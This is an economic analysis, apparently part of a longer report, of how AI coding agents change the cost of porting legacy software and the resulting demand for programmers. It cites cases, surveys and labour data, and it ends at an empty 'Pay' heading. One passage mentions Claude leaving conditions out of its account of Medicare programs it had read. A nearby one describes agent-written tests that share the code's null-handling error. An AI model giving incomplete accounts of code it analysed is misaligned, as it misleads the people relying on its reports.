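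The saving is large under any of these assumptions, and the people probably cost more than the tokens. The same seems true of other projects. According to Gergely, two engineers at Uber spent four months using AI to move 600,000 tests to a newer version of a testing library. At the same rate, their pay would come to about $200,000, before any AI costs. Engineer's Codex counts the rebuild of Shopify's Shop app among the rewrites that AI has made worthwhile. Six engineers did it in 12 weeks, and their pay would come to about $415,000.

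Like Bun's owner, GitHub didn't actually save the difference. Toub says agents made "an entire category of project feasible", which means the company would otherwise have kept its TypeScript code. Any return on the $297,000 therefore has to come from a better program. In GitHub's own tests, the new runtime was three to six times faster as a separate program and six to 21 times faster inside another program, an option customers have to switch on.

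### What the average programme costs

Surveys cover many more projects, including disappointing ones. Kyndryl (2025), an IT services company that helps customers run and modernize mainframes, provides the closest figure to an average price. It surveyed 500 senior leaders at organisations with mainframes. The average project to modernize programs on the mainframe cost $7.2 million, down 21% from $9.1 million in 2024.

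This doesn't show the effect of coding agents. These projects left the programs on the mainframe, so many of them involved no port. Kyndryl attributes the lower costs mainly to cheaper software licences, hardware and labour. AI may have helped reduce labour costs, but the report doesn't separate its share. According to Gixtools' *Kyndryl* (2024), average costs had also fallen the year before. Agents could do far less then. The 2025 survey also came before every port in the table.

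The survey's figures for returns are even less certain. The average return on these projects rose from 114% to 288% in a year. If return means benefit minus cost, divided by cost, the 21% fall in cost would have raised it only to about 170%. The rest of the increase must come from larger benefits, many of which were still only expected.

Even a survey from late 2026 would probably show a smaller fall than GitHub's, because agents affect only part of what a programme costs:

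    fall in total cost = share of the cost affected × fall in that share

If translating code accounts for 20% of a $9.1 million programme and agents make it 90% cheaper, the total cost falls by 18%, or about $1.6 million. Even free translation would save only 20%. GitHub's port consisted almost entirely of writing and checking code, so nearly all of its cost was for work that agents could do. A bank also has to pay for machines, licences, data transfer and months of running the old and new systems in parallel.

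Agents can reduce some of these other costs, but the cost of checking code has fallen more slowly than the cost of writing it. In July, Fowler reported the findings of another retreat, run by the consultancy Thoughtworks. The first was that the bottleneck is now verifying code rather than generating it. Thoughtworks also considered the gap between what executives and engineers expect of AI a bigger risk than any technical limitation. The consultancy works on legacy systems itself and called their modernization the clearest source of near-term value from AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate what the technology can do.

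A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines in months, and knows many board members in government and finance who would love to believe it. Sumner's agents wrote a million lines in under two weeks, but none of the cases in the table is a port of a legacy system that size. Alves and colleagues tested the agent on about 3% of the more than one million lines in the mall software's core and the two modules they studied.

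Late in 2026, most large organizations were still struggling to modernize. *AI overtakes legacy replacement in Kyndryl modernisation* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 98% of the 2,000 business and technology leaders Kyndryl (2026) surveyed had delayed modernization and suffered setbacks. They now gave adopting AI a higher priority than replacing legacy systems, and many were spending more on old and new systems at once. Money that might have paid for a port may be going to other AI projects.

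Cheap porting may still change how owners organise the work. Fowler's colleagues used to advise against copying an old system as it was, because users may ignore half its features and the owner would pay to port them all. One specialist at the May retreat now believes that a straight port should always come first, because it costs much less than it used to and the system is easier to change afterwards. The owner would then decide what to remove or redesign in the new language, and would pay for that work separately.

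## Which costs remain once the code is written?

Suppose translating the code makes up 40% of the cost of a port, and agents make translation 90% cheaper. The whole port then costs 36% less. Even if translation were free, the port would cost only 40% less.

Those shares are only illustrative, and so are the ones in this table, which splits a $10 million port into the five costs that every port has:

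| | By hand | Translation 90% cheaper | Understanding and testing also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | $1.5m | $1.5m | $0.75m |
| Translation | $4.0m | $0.4m | $0.4m |
| Testing and review | $2.0m | $2.0m | $1.0m |
| Cutover | $1.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Delay to other work | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Total | $10.0m | $6.4m | $4.65m |

Once translation is cheap, reducing its cost further saves little. In the middle column, translation is about 6% of the total cost, so making it free would save another $0.4 million, while halving the cost of understanding and testing would save $1.75 million. In the last column, cutover and delay make up more than half of the remaining cost.

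Measurements of how much of a migration's cost goes to rewriting code are hard to find. The closest evidence is in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, which describes migrations where a model wrote about three quarters of the changes and, by the developers' estimate, halved the total time. If the model saved three quarters of the rewriting time and nothing else, rewriting must have been about two thirds of the work. But *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes models also helping to find the places that needed changing and to validate the results, so the true share could be lower. These migrations also changed programs in place, without a new machine or a cutover, so rewriting is probably a much smaller part of the cost of replacing a bank's ledger.

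The table also holds the other costs constant while code gets cheaper. Some may rise, because agents can produce more code than people can check.

### Tests nobody has written

A language model usually preserves a program's meaning when it translates the code, but this isn't guaranteed, so the owner has to find the places where the meaning changed. Programmers rarely check the output of a compiler, which also translates code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) explains that a compiler may rearrange a program to make it faster but has to preserve its meaning, and that a compiler that doesn't has a bug.

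Bun and GitHub already had large test suites for this, though Bun's suite still missed some regressions. Owners of legacy software often have to build the tests first, as Mistral's team did for the reservoir simulator. The obvious way to save money is to have agents write the tests too.

*building sqlite with a small swarm* shows what can go wrong. Its author had Claude, Codex and Gemini build a database engine modelled on SQLite, in about 19,000 lines of Rust. The engine passed 282 tests, all written by AI. The author didn't bother with SQLite's official test suite because the engine would certainly fail it. A commenter pointed to a mistake in a very short query:

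    select null || 'hello'

In SQL, the language of most databases, "null" marks a missing value and "||" joins two pieces of text. Joining an unknown value to "hello" gives an unknown result, so the correct answer is null. The new engine answered "NULLhello", as if the missing value were the word "NULL".

An agent that handles null incorrectly in the code may make the same mistake in the test, and the test will pass despite the error. This engine was an experiment, so the mistake probably did no harm. In a bank's customer records, the same mistake could put the word "NULL" on thousands of letters. At Google, people review the model's code as they would any other code and add tests for changed lines that have none.

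Tests often don't measure speed. A database can find a customer by going straight to the right row or by reading row after row until it finds the right one. Both methods give the same answer, and nobody will notice the difference on a test file of 100 customers, but with 100 million customers, reading row by row could be too slow to use. The IRS had to run its Java programs on realistic amounts of data to discover that they were too slow, and such runs take machines and people's time.

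The flaws that Vercel found in vinext showed that security needs separate checks too. A port can be less secure than the original even if it behaves the same way. Suppose a COBOL program accepts any account number it receives, but only two other programs on the same mainframe can send it one. If the owner ports it faithfully to a server that customers' phones can reach, a stranger may be able to send it account numbers as well.

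### Who reads the code?

Nobody read all 800,000 lines of GitHub's new Copilot runtime. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading them would have taken one engineer 2,000 hours, or a full working year. At the $300,000 a year used earlier for an engineer's pay, that would have roughly doubled the estimated $297,000 cost of the port.

The best evidence on how companies cope with so much code comes from ordinary software work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the main code.

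Over ten months, the developers went from 21 pull requests a month each to 44. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of it stayed the same. By this estimate, AI raised output by about 12% at first and by about 50% as developers used the tools more. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once, and it is unclear whether better models caused it.

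The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the pull requests don't seem to have been padding.

Reviewers couldn't keep up when the company's number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved many of the others without comment.

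This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, programmers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their old level, while pull requests as a whole rose to 1.8 times, and the data can't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. These measures also cover only faults that somebody notices, so a wrong rounding rule could go uncounted until an audit.

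Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the company's software created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer parts also use newer technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. The older parts are a core written in Ruby from 2012 onwards, which is still newer than most COBOL.

An earlier experiment also found that AI was little help in mature code. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers a total of 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and chose at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster.

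The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The programmers' mistaken belief matters more, because almost every reported saving from a port depends on someone's estimate of how long the work would have taken without an agent.

METR (2026), which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with 57 programmers. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI this time, and the newcomers took 4% less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly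 assigned to be done without AI. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain was larger.

### From more code to finished software

Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that programmers report doing a day's work in minutes. Much less of that gain reaches the people who use the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. With every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, programmers wrote about 17 times as many lines and saved 180% more changes. They worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (versions ready for users).

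Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can take the place of the other. At zero, the two would be like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are no use to anyone. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, gives:

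    output = (0.5 × code^-3 + 0.5 × human effort^-3)^(-1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26%. These percentages are only an illustration, because the full model has several stages, but they show how quickly extra code stops helping if nobody has more time to deal with it.

Even the extra releases may not have been worth much to users. Across four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces.

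The same thing seems to happen inside companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks and projects that teams completed did not increase significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. He et al. found no extra rounds of revision at their company, perhaps because it had already handed so much of the reviewing to AI.

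None of these studies measured porting. GitHub's public data leave out most internal company software, where legacy systems tend to be, and a port isn't supposed to produce a stream of new releases. Programmers can also check a port's output against the old program's, which they can't do with new software. So review may delay a port less than it delays other work, at least where such comparison is possible. Most of the data also predate the strongest agents of late 2026.

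### Switching over

At Bun's price of 31 cents a line, translating the IRS's 200,000 lines would cost about $62,000. The IRS's estimate of what a delay could cost works out to about $16,000 an hour, so a delay of less than four hours could cost as much as the whole translation.

During a parallel run, the owner pays for two systems and for people to investigate every difference between them. Agents can shorten some of this work. A team can replay a year of stored transactions in days, and an agent can sort the mismatches by likely cause. But replaying old transactions won't show how the system performs with live customers at its busiest time, which for a tax agency comes once a year.

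The data has to move as well as the program. Forty years of records may include accounts with no date of birth, or impossible dates such as 31 February that the old system accepted. A new database may reject these records, and someone has to decide how to correct each one. An agent can find every impossible date in an afternoon, but it can't work out the customer's real date of birth. A bank may also have only a weekend to copy everything and check that the totals agree before it reopens on Monday.

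In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform. The records arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail, affecting all of TSB's branches and many of its 5.2 million customers. The bank didn't return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million. They later fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

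Fines like these help explain why approval is slow. A bank's managers have to show a regulator that they understood the risks and tested for them, and a manager who may be personally liable has good reason to ask for another month of parallel running. Cheaper code does not reduce that liability, and it may lead to more questions if the manager has to explain how the bank checked a million lines that no employee had read.

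Staff then have to learn the new system. A COBOL programmer who could repair the nightly interest run from memory may need months to become as useful in Java. Bun's literal translation spared Sumner's team some of this relearning. Staff also need time to learn to work with agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, light users of AI gained nothing, while the heaviest users roughly tripled their output. Some of the heaviest users may have relied on AI so much because they were already productive.

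Anthropic says in *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* that change management still determines how fast a project moves, even when agents can finish the code in months. This deserves some weight because Anthropic sells the agents and would gain from promising customers more.

### Maintaining code that no person wrote

Owners port old software largely to make it cheaper to maintain, so a port that is hard to maintain defeats much of the purpose. Colleagues can usually ask a human programmer why a line is there, but when an agent wrote the line, the only record of the reason may be a log that nobody kept. The bank could end up with Java that is as hard to understand as the COBOL it replaced, including a 77 rule that nobody can explain in either language.

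The studies that He and colleagues review disagree. Some find that AI tools make programs more complex, that programmers have to rework agents' code more often, and that the added maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced people. But in one controlled experiment, programmers who extended code that others had written with AI's help found it no harder to change than code written without it. People had helped to write that code, so the result may not hold for a million lines written by agents alone.

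An owner can use agents for maintenance too, but they also cost money. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The higher figure is about $10,000 per developer per year, which is small compared with an engineer's pay but would recur for as long as the company relied on agents.

### Agents that check agents

Agents can also do much of the checking, and in 2026 companies were already letting them. Sumner's reviewing agents caught a memory bug that the compiler had accepted. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewed more pull requests than people did, and the rate of reversals didn't rise. In September, GitHub began letting Copilot approve changes as well as comment on them (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). If approval by an agent proves safe for most changes, the review queue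 could become much shorter.

Companies can also make changes easier to check by standardizing their code. At Spotify, an agent called Honk carries out code migrations across thousands of repositories. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes the backlog of pull requests this created and a push to standardize the code. If a thousand programs have the same layout, an automatic check that works for one is likely to work for the others.

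The cost of making code fast is falling too, because an agent can measure the result of each attempt. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show the full saving. *The benchmarkpocalypse* goes further and argues that writing specialized fast code now costs many orders of magnitude less than it did when a company had to hire a top engineer for it. The text-search engine it discusses is slower overall than the standard Rust one, but an owner who needs speed on one job could still gain by having an agent build something for that job alone.

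Checks by agents are weakest where the checker can make the same mistake as the writer, as probably happened with the SQLite clone. Reviewing with a different model may help, but different models are trained on much of the same public code. An agent's explanation isn't a safe substitute for reading the code either, since Claude left conditions out of its account of the Medicare programs even where it had read the relevant code.

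Comparison testing is a better check for a port, because the old program's output doesn't depend on any model's understanding of the code. Agents can do much of the work, at a cost that should keep falling with the price of tokens. But comparison testing only works while the old system still runs. An owner who switches off the mainframe as soon as the new system goes live saves its running costs, but can't use the old program to check the amount if a customer disputes an interest payment six months later.

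## Does cheaper porting mean less work for programmers?

Agents reduce the hours that people spend on each port. They also make ports cheaper, so software owners may pay for ports they would otherwise have skipped. Programmers' total work on ports is the hours per port multiplied by the number of ports, so it could rise or fall.

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. Suppose each worker can now make ten. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker. If a lower price leads customers to buy more than a hundred a day, the firm has to hire.

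### How many more ports would it take?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. For large price changes, it is simplest to assume that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price. The number of ports is then proportional to price^-e, and total hours stay the same when:

    old hours × old price^-e = new hours × new price^-e

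Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the break-even elasticity:

    e = ln(old hours / new hours) / ln(old price / new price)

Programmers get more work in total if demand is more elastic than this break-even level, and less if it is less elastic. When labour is the only cost and pay doesn't change, the price falls in the same proportion as the hours, so the break-even is 1. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same rule for industries in general, assuming competition forces prices down in line with costs.

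Agents raise the break-even because their owners have to pay for tokens, so the price falls by less than the hours do. In the Bun port, 11 days of one engineer's time and $165,000 of tokens replaced an estimated 750 days of work (three engineers for 250 days each). At an assumed $1,000 per engineer-day:

    Work:        750 days / 11 days    = 68.2
    Price:       $750,000 / $176,000   = 4.26
    Break-even:  ln 68.2 / ln 4.26     ≈ 2.9

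A price drop of about three quarters would have to lead owners to buy 68 times as many ports to keep the same number of engineers busy. But 11 days understates the human work, since it leaves out Sumner's colleagues and everything after the merge. The table shows how the break-even changes with ten times as much human work, and with tokens at a tenth of the cost.

| Human work per port | Token bill | Price | Rise in ports needed | Break-even elasticity |
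|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $165,000 | $176,000 | 68-fold | 2.9 |
| 110 days | $165,000 | $275,000 | 6.8-fold | 1.9 |
| 11 days | $16,500 | $27,500 | 68-fold | 1.3 |
| 110 days | $16,500 | $126,500 | 6.8-fold | 1.1 |

Cheaper tokens bring the break-even back towards 1, but the bill may not shrink if agents use more of them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents' requests grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell.

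The break-even for GitHub's port is about 1.3, lower than for Bun's. This follows from the earlier estimate that the port took about 142 days of staff time and cost $297,000, compared with $1.5 million for five engineers working for a year.

The illustrative port of a large legacy system fell in price from $10 million to $6.4 million when translation became 90% cheaper. If $8 million of the original price paid for people and the whole saving came from their work, the break-even is again about 1.3, and the number of ports would have to rise only 1.8-fold.

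All this assumes that customers pay less when porting costs less. About 40% of US coders work in an industry that includes many software contractors, according to *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026). A contractor that uses agents but keeps charging the old price needs fewer programmer hours and attracts no extra customers. Competition should eventually bring the price down, though perhaps slowly where few firms know a system well enough to bid.

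### Cloth, steel and cars

Demand has sometimes grown fast enough to create jobs in an industry that was automating. In US cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Much later, lower prices stopped leading people to buy more. US broad-fabric mills employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Some of those jobs went to foreign competitors, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

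Bessen found the same rise and fall in steel and cars, and made rough estimates of how elastic demand was near the beginning and end of each industry's history:

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation comes from Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. When stone becomes cheaper, people start using it to pave roads or to replace brick. At a high price, most uses aren't worth paying for, so a price cut adds many new ones. Once people can afford nearly every use, a further cut adds few.

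The same thing can happen with ports. Suppose 100 owners each have a program like Bun, and the value of a port to them is spread evenly between zero and $1 million. If a port costs $750,000, 25 owners buy one. With values spread this way, the elasticity is the price divided by the difference between $1 million and the price, so here it is 3, just above the break-even of 2.9. If the price falls to $176,000, 82 owners buy, but the elasticity falls to 0.2. The number of ports more than triples, while the total work drops from 18,750 days to about 900.

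High elasticity at the old price therefore doesn't guarantee more work. A very large price cut can satisfy most of the unmet demand at once, and in this example the average elasticity over the whole fall in price is only 0.8. Programmers would do better if most ports were worth far less than $750,000 to their owners, because then almost nobody would have paid for one done by hand.

### Old tasks and new ones

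Agents take over only some of the tasks in a port. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe three effects of such a change on the demand for labour. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). The product becomes cheaper to make, which can increase demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks can also appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

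In their model, automation always reduces labour's share of the value produced, but it reduces total demand for labour only if displacement outweighs the other effects. In the Bun example, labour's share of the cost falls from 100% to 6%, or to 40% if the port includes 110 days of human work.

The port did create some new tasks, such as writing the guide for the agents and correcting their instructions. After the merge, the team set up automatic tests that feed unusual input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Sumner says the system sends any bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. By July the system had run the parsers 100 billion times and produced around 15 proposed changes. This work is useful, but there is too little of it to create many jobs.

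Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue that the threat to jobs comes from machines that replace people but barely lower the price, not from the most brilliant automation. Such machines displace workers without attracting many new customers. In the table for Bun, too, an agent with a large token bill is worse for programmers than a cheap one that needs the same amount of human work.

### Why demand might grow a lot

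Many old systems still need replacing, including the 11 US government systems that GAO judged to be in the worst state. A moderate price cut could make replacement worthwhile for some owners. By the earlier calculation, a new Business Master File might save the IRS running costs worth $1.19 billion today, but it could cost $1.25 billion. If the price fell by 36%, as in the $10 million example, the project would cost $800 million and be worth doing. Much of that money would pay for people.

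A port that nobody would have done by hand, such as Bun's, also takes no work from anyone. The 11 days Sumner spent on it were extra work. Agents can eliminate only the porting hours that people would otherwise have worked, and the high cost of porting had kept those hours low.

Owners may also port the same program more than once. The part of Bun that translates JavaScript has already been ported twice, from Go to Zig by hand and from Zig to Rust by agents. Sumner says that until very recently the choice of language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. But if a port costs $176,000, an owner can switch again when a better language comes along. Programmers also keep writing new software, and some of it will be legacy software by the 2040s.

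Easier maintenance could lead to more work on new features too. The essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) argues that demand for software is highly elastic and far from its limit. Mechanized farms needed fewer workers because people can eat only so much. The amount of software, however, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code. The essay doesn't estimate the elasticity.

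Its main argument that engineers' jobs are safe also applies less well to porting. The essay divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, and says AI has mostly shortened the building. In a port, the new program must mostly do what the old one did, so people have less to decide. They still have plenty of delivery work, particularly at a bank.

### Why it might not

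Optimists often cite the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. Fortune (2026) points out that efficiency has this effect only if there is unmet demand. It gives two cases where automation didn't help workers: cash machines didn't increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs.

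Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software but fewer developers, partly because companies lack ideas rather than people to carry them out. This argument is weaker for ports, since owners usually know which old systems need replacing. Schmidt also argues that AI raises efficiency faster than demand for developers grows, which is harder to dismiss when the hours for one job have fallen 68-fold.

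The stock of old programs is also limited. Suppose there are 10,000 the size of Bun, and 300 engineers port 100 a year by hand. The work would last a century. If each port took one engineer 11 working days, they could finish all 10,000 in under 18 months. At 110 days each, they would need almost 15 years. Repeat ports and newly ageing programs would add to the work, but a boom in porting could still be short.

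Some owners still won't port their software at the lower price. A bank that turned down a $10 million port may turn it down at $6.4 million too, particularly if its main fear was a failed cutover, since cheaper translation does little to reduce that fear.

Upkeep could affect programmers' workload more than the ports themselves, because much of what owners spend on it pays programmers. If ten people maintain a system and eight can maintain its replacement, the owner needs 30 fewer programmer-years over 15 years. That is ten times the work Sumner estimated for porting Bun by hand. The owner might have the two spare programmers build long-delayed features, or might not replace them when they leave. Programmers could therefore do more porting and still have less work overall.

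### What the estimates suggest

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for ports, or a recent one for software in general. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) accepts that cheaper software makes more uses worthwhile, but leaves open whether total demand will grow more than proportionally.

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that real software output in the US has grown by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.3% a year. If prices fell as fast as productivity rose, and lower prices caused all the growth in output, the elasticity of demand would be about 2.2. That may well be too high, because rising incomes and the spread of smartphones would have increased demand for software anyway.

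Even at an elasticity of 2.2, total work would fall by about 64% if each port took 11 days of human work, as in one version of the Bun port. It would rise by about a third if each took 110 days, as in the other version, and by nearly half for ports like the $10 million one. The amount of work agents leave for people may therefore matter as much as how strongly owners respond to the price.

Bessen expects growing demand to keep creating developer jobs, and doubts that a productivity gain of "a mere 50 percent" would change a decades-old pattern. That argument is reasonable for software work in general, where case studies find gains of about that size, but it doesn't apply to a task where the gain may be 7-fold or 68-fold. Bessen also says that jobs could fall if people ran out of uses for new software, or if software no longer needed any human labour.

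Economists have also estimated how demand for AI models responds to price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a 1% price cut raises use by just over 1% in the short run. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared similar tasks that businesses gave to Claude and found that a 1% higher cost went with only 0.29% less use. Both estimates are preliminary, and they are little evidence about demand for ports, because a company can use more tokens without ordering any more software.

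Demirer and colleagues studied GitHub programmers and found no rise in the total use of new apps, which suggests that demand responded weakly. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet. A port avoids the second problem because the original software already has users.

Demand may also take time to respond. Crane and Soto think an increase in coding jobs is more likely in the long run, once businesses have developed new products. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that adopting an AI coding assistant reduced firms' technical hiring by 29% after one year. A company can notice within a year that it needs fewer people for its existing work, but a bank could easily take that long to decide whether to approve a port.

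## What has happened to programmers' jobs and pay?

By mid-2026, US employers were advertising more software jobs than when Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, but they were hiring fewer than half as many software engineers as in 2022. Total employment of developers was still growing slowly in 2025, the latest year with official figures, but young developers had fared worse. These figures cover all software work, and porting is probably a small part of it.

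### Postings, hires and jobs

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, publishes the most widely quoted figures on demand for programmers. It found that US postings for software developers rose almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. Its researchers consider the timing notable but don't claim that coding agents caused the rise.

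Software postings rose from a very low point and were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, so they would have to grow another 38% to return to it. The occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the most postings after 2022 and recovered the most over the past year. Some of this recovery may be an ordinary rebound after a slump. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and these jobs may have little to do with older software.

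Senior roles accounted for 71% of that year's growth. They made up 69.3% of software postings in early 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If both figures define "senior" in the same way and total postings grew by 15%, senior postings grew by about 15% and other postings by about 14%, so the recovery was not limited to senior roles. The bigger problem for junior programmers is how few software postings are for them. By comparison, only about 14% of postings across all US jobs are for senior positions.

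More recent figures are less encouraging. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March. Rachitsky also uses job-change records from Live Data Technologies, which show that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the peak in 2022.

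| Measure | Coverage | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings (Indeed) | US software developers | February 2025 to June 2026 | up almost 15% |
| Openings (TrueUp) | engineers at technology companies worldwide | year to November 2026 | up 2.5% |
| Hires (Live Data) | US software engineers | May 2025 to April 2026 | 113,000, less than half the 2022 peak |
| Developers' jobs (official) | US | 2024 to 2025 | up 1.4% |
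| Programmers' jobs (official) | US | 2024 to 2025 | down 8.6% |

These results can all be true because the sources cover different employers and months and measure different things. A bank that wants to move its ledger off COBOL, for example, may advertise on Indeed but isn't one of the technology companies TrueUp covers. A posting may lead to one hire, many or none, and employment depends on departures as well as hires. Suppose a company with 1,000 programmers hires 200 in a boom year and loses 150. A few years later it hires 90 and loses 60. It still grows by 30 programmers that year, even though its hiring has fallen by more than half.

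Openings have risen 44% since January 2024, while hires have fallen 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. Employers may also have become more selective, or may be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

### Why official figures separate programmers from developers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats "computer programmers" and "software developers" as separate occupations. Developers work out what users need and design the software. Programmers write, change and test the code. According to the *Computer Programmers* entry in O*NET OnLine, a US government-sponsored database of occupations, programmers work from specifications that developers or others have drawn up.

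The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 110,800 programmers and 1,717,800 software developers in 2025. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that programmers' employment had fallen 27.5%. That was a large fall, but programmers held about one fifteenth as many jobs as software developers, whose employment was growing. The fall also continued a long decline from the early 2000s, when the US had more than 700,000 programmers.

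The two occupations are not clearly separated. The O*NET entry lists "Java Developer" among programmers' job titles, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* notes that the duties overlap in some businesses. If a company renames its programmers "software engineers", the official number of programmers can fall without anyone losing a job. Estimates of the current total also vary by source. BLS put it at 121,200 for 2024, but Data USA's *Computer programmers* gives 297,506 for the same year. BLS relies mainly on employers' reports, whereas Data USA uses a census survey in which people describe their own work.

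Programmers seem to be the group most exposed to cheaper porting, because porting a program means writing code to match an existing design. BLS lists rewriting programs to run on different platforms as one of several typical duties for programmers, but its job count doesn't show how much of their time this takes.

BLS expects the number of programmers to fall 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, and the number of developers to rise 10.2%, to 1,892,600. A year earlier, it expected the number of developers to grow 16%, to 1,961,400 in 2034, a projection that O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* still lists. The new figure is about 69,000 lower, even though it is for a year later.

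Neither projection predicts what coding agents will do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Employment Projections* (2026) that it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, because it has no data on how much faster AI might raise productivity in one industry than in another. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that. Agents' scores on porting tests roughly doubled within about six months of 2026, so the warning may already apply to software.

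### Pay

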